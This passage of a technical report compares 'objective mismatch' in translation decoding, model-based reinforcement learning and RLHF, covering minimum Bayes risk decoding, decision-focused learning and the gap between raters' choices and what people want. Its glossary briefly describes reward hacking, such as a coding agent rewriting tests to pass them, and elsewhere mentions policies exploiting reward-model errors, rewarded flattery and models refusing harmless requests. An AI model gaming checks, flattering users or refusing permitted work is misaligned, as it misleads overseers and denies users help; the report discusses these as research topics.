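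Pretraining still limits what the later stage can build on. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises research in which reinforcement learning mostly amplified patterns already present after pretraining, so the same method produced different behaviour when the pretraining data changed. It also warns that success over many attempts is an imperfect measure of what a base model can do.

RLVR helps a user who receives a single answer, even if the base model could have found the same solution within 200 attempts. The base model's wider range is valuable when a reliable checker can pick out the one correct attempt during use, as in formal theorem proving. Without a checker, the user has to find that attempt among the wrong ones, and pass@k overstates how useful the model is.

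## Whether the senses name one problem, and how to tell them apart

Translation researchers, control researchers and the developers of chat assistants mostly found their own remedies for mismatch. If the problem is the same in all three fields, a remedy from one should also work in the others.

### The case for one problem

Lambert treats the 2020 problem and the RLHF problem as the same problem. In his 2026 lecture on preference data, he describes objective mismatch as optimising a proxy for what we care about, and calls a reward model's benchmark accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

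The mathematics supports this view and extends it to translation. In the standard version of all three settings, developers fit a model by likelihood and then search for whatever the model rates most highly:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \; \log p_\theta(\text{data}), \qquad \hat y = \arg\max_y \; s_{\hat\theta}(y)$$

In translation, $s$ is the log-probability of a sentence, and beam search looks for a sentence that maximises it. In model-based reinforcement learning, $s$ is the predicted reward of a plan. In RLHF, $s$ is the reward model's score for an answer, and the pairwise loss is the negative log-likelihood of the raters' choices. Neither formula has a term for what people want from $\hat y$.

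All three settings also share a symptom, in that a harder search can make the result worse. In RLHF this is called overoptimisation, and in control it happens when a planner exploits errors in its model. Translation researchers call it the "beam search curse". *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) cites several studies in which translations generally got worse as the search for the most probable sentence became more thorough.

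### The case for separate problems

The fitted model generates the text in translation, predicts the consequences of actions in control, and defines the goal in RLHF. If a dynamics model is wrong, the plan fails and the environment returns a low reward, but training gives no sign of an error in a reward model because the policy's score still rises.

Parts of Lambert's lecture also support this view. Lambert distinguishes the costs used in control engineering, which are physical and measurable, from human preferences, which are unstable and may not fit on a single scale. He says that RLHF inherited reinforcement learning's optimisation methods but not their guarantees, because those assume a fixed, known reward.

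One way to decide between the two views is to ask whether the mismatch would disappear if developers had unlimited data and a network that could represent any function. If so, it came from an imperfect fit. Otherwise, it must come from the goal or from the way the model is used.

### A perfect model of human text

A model's most probable output, called the mode, can be useless even if the model gives every text exactly the probability it has in the training distribution. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a scientific paper with $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, where some training examples instead contain one of ten bad texts. Because the probability of a good abstract is divided among so many, a bad text becomes the mode once the share of bad examples exceeds $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$. If one example in a trillion is bad, the mode is bad, but a random sample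 from the model has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being bad.

Exact searches of real models found something similar. The most probable output was empty for 57.7 per cent of sentences given to a Chinese–English translator and for 70.7 per cent of prompts given to a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. These models are imperfect, so the figures alone don't show that the data cause the empty outputs. But the most probable output was empty more often for longer Chinese sentences, even though the model gave the empty output a lower probability for them. This fits the explanation, since the probability is spread over more good translations when a sentence is longer. When Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable translation of a fixed length, the results were nearly always fluent if the length was sufficient.

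Random sampling has the opposite weakness. If each word of a 100-word story has a 10 per cent chance of being misspelt, the mode has no errors but a typical sample has ten. Only about one sample in 38,000 has none. (Yoshida and colleagues give this chance as $10^{-100}$, which is actually the chance that every word is misspelt.)

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A perfect model of text therefore still needs a decoding rule that suits the metric. Minimum Bayes risk decoding picks the text with the highest expected score when the model's own outputs serve as references:

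$$y^* = \arg\max_{h} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[u(y,h)\right] \;\approx\; \arg\max_{h} \; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} u\left(y^{(s)}, h\right)$$

Here $u(y,h)$ is the metric's score for candidate $h$ against reference $y$. In practice, the decoder samples $S$ texts, scores each one against all of them and returns the one with the highest average score. This procedure needs no human reference, but 30 samples require 900 comparisons.

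Suppose a model can produce four translations. An overlap metric gives a score of 1 to identical sentences, 0.8 to any two of the last three, and 0.1 to the first paired with any other.

| Candidate | Probability | Expected overlap score |
|---|---|---|
| They moved it to Monday. | 0.30 | 0.370 |
| The meeting was postponed until Monday. | 0.26 | 0.642 |
| The meeting was delayed until Monday. | 0.24 | 0.638 |
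| The meeting was put off until Monday. | 0.20 | 0.630 |

The first sentence is the most probable, but the second is the best choice for this metric because it resembles most of what the model might write. If the metric gave 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, each sentence's expected score would equal its probability, so the first sentence would be the best choice. Eikema and Aziz point out that choosing the most probable sentence, the mode, is the right rule only for this exact-match metric, which nobody considers adequate for translation.

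Eikema and Aziz tested the method with 30 samples per sentence, using METEOR, another translation metric, both to choose the output and to judge it. On text like the training data, the average score across six translation directions was 30.2, against 29.4 for beam search. On separate test sets, it was 28.8 against 28.6. The gains came from Nepali and Sinhala, which had little training data. Between German and English, beam search scored higher, 37.1 to 34.4 on the test sets. They suggest that more samples might close this gap.

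Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, set a limit on how much expected score the method can lose compared with the best possible output. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; 2\,W(P_{\text{human}}, P_{\text{model}}) + 3\left(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{1/2} + \frac{36\,(d\log d)^{1/2}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples, $d$ is the number of dimensions the metric uses to represent a text, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between human texts and the model's. The first term is zero for a perfect model, and the other two shrink as the decoder takes more samples. Likelihood training therefore causes no lasting mismatch if the decoder uses the right metric. The proof covers only metrics of a certain form, which excludes some leading learned ones.

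If the decoder uses the wrong metric, the bound gains a term that neither more data nor more samples can remove. The four translations show that a loss can remain, which the bound alone doesn't prove because it is only an upper limit. A decoder that used exact matching would choose the first sentence however many samples it took, and score 0.370 instead of 0.642 on overlap. Similarly, a decoder that maximises expected BLEU leaves any gap between BLEU and readers' opinions in place.

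For some kinds of answers, the decoder can do better than choosing among samples. If the answers are numbers and the metric is squared error, the best response is the average of the samples, which may not be one of them. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) applies this idea to structured answers from large language models and reports better results than choosing among the sampled texts.

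### An exact model of the world

If the dynamics model is exact, an ideal planner faces no mismatch, because the simulation lemma then bounds the loss at zero. But the model has to be exact wherever the planner might go, and *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* warns that a network with limited capacity may remain inaccurate even with infinite data.

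Operations researchers have studied the same choice between training for prediction and training for decisions. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares two methods. One fits a model by likelihood and then optimises the decision. The other chooses the model's parameters by how well the resulting decisions perform.

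If some setting of the parameters matches reality exactly and there is enough data, the likelihood method is better, in that its loss is no more likely than the other method's to exceed any given amount. This is because the loss near the best decision grows roughly with the square of the error in the parameters, and maximum likelihood estimates the parameters as precisely as possible with large samples.

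The order reverses if no parameter setting makes the model correct. Suppose a shop loses £1 for every kilogram of rice left over and £1 for every kilogram it runs short. Demand is 10 kg on nine days in ten and 100 kg on the tenth. The shop's model assumes that demand follows an exponential distribution, whose only parameter is the mean.

| Method | Fitted mean | Order | Average daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
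| Likelihood, then optimise | 19.0 kg | 13.2 kg | £11.54 |
| Fit to the cost of decisions | 14.4 kg | 10.0 kg | £9.00 |

The best order is the median of demand, 10 kg. An exponential distribution fitted by maximum likelihood has the right mean, but its median is 13.2 kg, and no amount of data will correct that error. Fitting the distribution to minimize the cost instead gives the right order, although the mean is then wrong.

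Taken literally, the 2023 theory implies that even the slightest error in the model's form reverses the ranking. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) finds that with limited data the ranking changes gradually as the error grows, and that likelihood can still be better when the model is nearly right. Both papers study single decisions, so their results apply to long sequences of actions only by analogy. The results do fit the robotics experiments in which value-aware losses helped small networks more than large ones.

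### A perfect model of raters' choices

Suppose a reward model predicts exactly how often raters would choose any answer over any other. The policy then has no prediction errors to exploit, so part of the mismatch in RLHF disappears, but the gap between what raters choose and what people want remains. If hurried raters approve of convincing wrong answers, even unlimited judgements of the same kind will only train the reward model to give those answers high scores more reliably.

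Lambert's lecture gives theoretical reasons for this gap. The economic justification for reducing preferences to one number is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, published in 1947. Under this theorem, a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy four conditions, one of which rules out circular preferences. Lambert says that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, though his reasons count mainly against a consistent, stable ranking and less against the other conditions.

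He also cites the economists Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that a choice is not the same as a preference, and Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a user might press thumbs-up for flattery while wishing not to be so easily flattered, and even a perfect record of the user's clicks would not reveal this wish.

By this test, RLHF contains two kinds of mismatch. The one between reward model and policy resembles the one between dynamics model and controller, because a perfectly fitted model would remove either. More data would not close the other gap, between raters' choices and what people want, just as it would not close the gap between BLEU and readers' opinions. The claim that all the senses name one problem is therefore too broad, but treating each field's problem as separate would hide what they share.

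### Which remedies carry over

The most direct remedy is to train on the desired score. Lambert and colleagues wrote in 2020 that feeding the task's reward back into training "exactly solves" the mismatch in theory, though existing methods were hard to scale to complex systems. Translation researchers could train directly on BLEU. Both cases need a score that someone can compute or measure. RLHF has no such score for the quality of an open-ended answer, and the reward model's output can't replace it because that output's accuracy is in doubt. Developers can avoid this problem only where a program can check the answer.

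Even with a computable score, training on it can be difficult. Decision-focused learning, the field that trains predictions for the decisions they support, often uses the loss

$$\ell(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

where $c$ holds the true costs, $\hat c$ the predicted ones and $w^*$ is the decision that looks cheapest. Suppose two routes take 20 and 25 minutes. Predictions of 10 and 15 are badly wrong but lead to the right route, so the loss is 0. Predictions of 23 and 22 are closer but lead to the wrong route, so the loss is 5. Small changes to a prediction usually leave the loss unchanged, until the choice of route flips and the loss jumps.

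In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) attribute unstable training to this mixture of flat and sharp regions. Their method uses the slope of the ordinary prediction loss to guide early training, then gradually reduces its influence. MIXER's initial cross-entropy training served a similar purpose for translation.

Remedies that improve a learned model's fit, such as collecting fresh data from the current policy, also apply to RLHF, but they don't make raters' choices a better guide to what people want.

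The table answers the four questions from the start of the report for each setting and adds the result of the unlimited-data test.

| | Text generation | Model-based reinforcement learning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does training optimise? | Likelihood of the next word | Likelihood of recorded transitions | Likelihood of raters' choices, then the reward model's score |
| What do people want? | Good text, often measured by BLEU or ROUGE | High reward in the task | Answers that serve users well |
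| Can anyone measure it during training? | The metric, yes; readers' opinions, only by sampling | Yes, by running the controller | Only through proxies, unless a program can check the answer |
| Which component do developers learn from data? | The text generator | The model of the environment | The reward, and then the policy |
| What remains after a perfect fit? | The choice of decoding rule, and any gap between metric and readers | Nothing, if the planner is ideal and the reward is right | The gap between raters' choices and what people want |

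### Similar terms

**Distribution shift** means that the data a model meets in use differ from its training data. A dynamics model fitted to data from a car on dry roads may fail on ice, even if it was trained with the right loss. Exposure bias is also a distribution shift. An objective mismatch can occur without a shift, as when a translation model gives a wrong word the highest probability after a correct opening like those in its training data.

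**Goodhart's law**, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down when people use it to control something. For example, a hospital judged by its emergency department waiting times might leave patients in ambulances outside, because the wait is only counted once they enter. The law concerns a measure that was informative before people optimised for it, whereas in an objective mismatch the training objective and the measure of success may never have agreed. Overoptimisation in RLHF is an example of both.

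**Reward hacking** is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests might rewrite the tests. A mismatch can lead to reward hacking but can also occur without it, as when a translation model has a low loss but a poor BLEU score.

**Reward misspecification** is an error in the reward itself. A designer might reward a cleaning robot for the dust it collects and forget to penalise it for breaking vases. The 2020 experiments took the reward as correct, so the mismatch in them was not reward misspecification. In RLHF, objective mismatch and reward misspecification overlap, because raters' choices may specify the wrong goal.

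**Training-inference mismatch** is a difference in arithmetic between two pieces of software. In reinforcement learning for language models, developers often use one engine to generate answers quickly and another to calculate the training updates. Even with the same parameters, the two can give the same token slightly different probabilities. If they differ by 1 per cent on each of 500 tokens, always in the same direction, the probabilities for the whole answer differ by a factor of about 145. The training update is then based on the wrong probabilities, although the objective hasn't changed.

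*TRIAGE* (2026), which aims to stabilise training with low-precision numbers, tested an indicator of which way training would move this gap. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the indicator was correct for a weighted 63 per cent of the tokens with large gaps. In a 30-billion-parameter model with a different set-up, its accuracy stayed below 50 per cent, so it was not reliable in general.

### Related uses in recent papers

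Some recent papers describe similar gaps in other words. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) describes a "mismatch between prediction error and decision quality", which is close to the 2020 meaning, and *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* says the two topics are related. *Combinatorial Optimization Augmented Machine Learning* (2026) calls ordinary prediction training "decision-agnostic" because it ignores the decision that follows.

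*DT²* (2026) extends the idea to digital twins, which are simulations of particular systems. Earlier decision-focused methods mostly aimed for a model whose best policy also does well in reality. *DT²* instead trains a model to rank a given set of policies correctly. A model could achieve one aim without the other, for example by identifying the best policy but misranking the rest.

"Objective-behavior misalignment" has a different meaning from "objective mismatch." *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) uses the term for systems with several objectives, where policies with similar scores may behave very differently. For instance, two delivery robots might take the same time and use the same energy, while one drives past a school and the other uses an empty road. This can happen even if neither robot was trained on the wrong quantity. The paper's definition identifies such pairs for inspection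 but doesn't determine whether the difference matters in use.

### Sentences that leave the meaning unclear

Even papers central to the subject sometimes use "objective mismatch" ambiguously.

| Source | Wording | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert, 2026 lecture | "the same mismatch, one level up" | In 2020 the learned model predicted what would happen, and in RLHF it judges what is good. In both cases, a more accurate model may lead to a worse policy. |
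| Lambert and Calandra | "drives these issues, which we describe as an objective mismatch" | Reward scores and later test results may not rise together, which we call objective mismatch. Developers who assume that they do may release models that refuse harmless requests. |
| *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* | "One of the main manifestations of objective mismatch" | A model trained to predict single steps can accumulate errors over many steps. Its single-step likelihood may not reveal how much these errors harm control. |

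Lambert's phrase leaves the levels undefined. In Lambert and Calandra's sentence, "objective mismatch" could mean the refusals, the developers' false assumption or the missing correlation. The survey's phrase refers to errors that build up over long predictions. These errors would make the predictions inaccurate even if nobody used the predictions for control, so they are a mismatch only when the training loss does not reflect their effect on the task.
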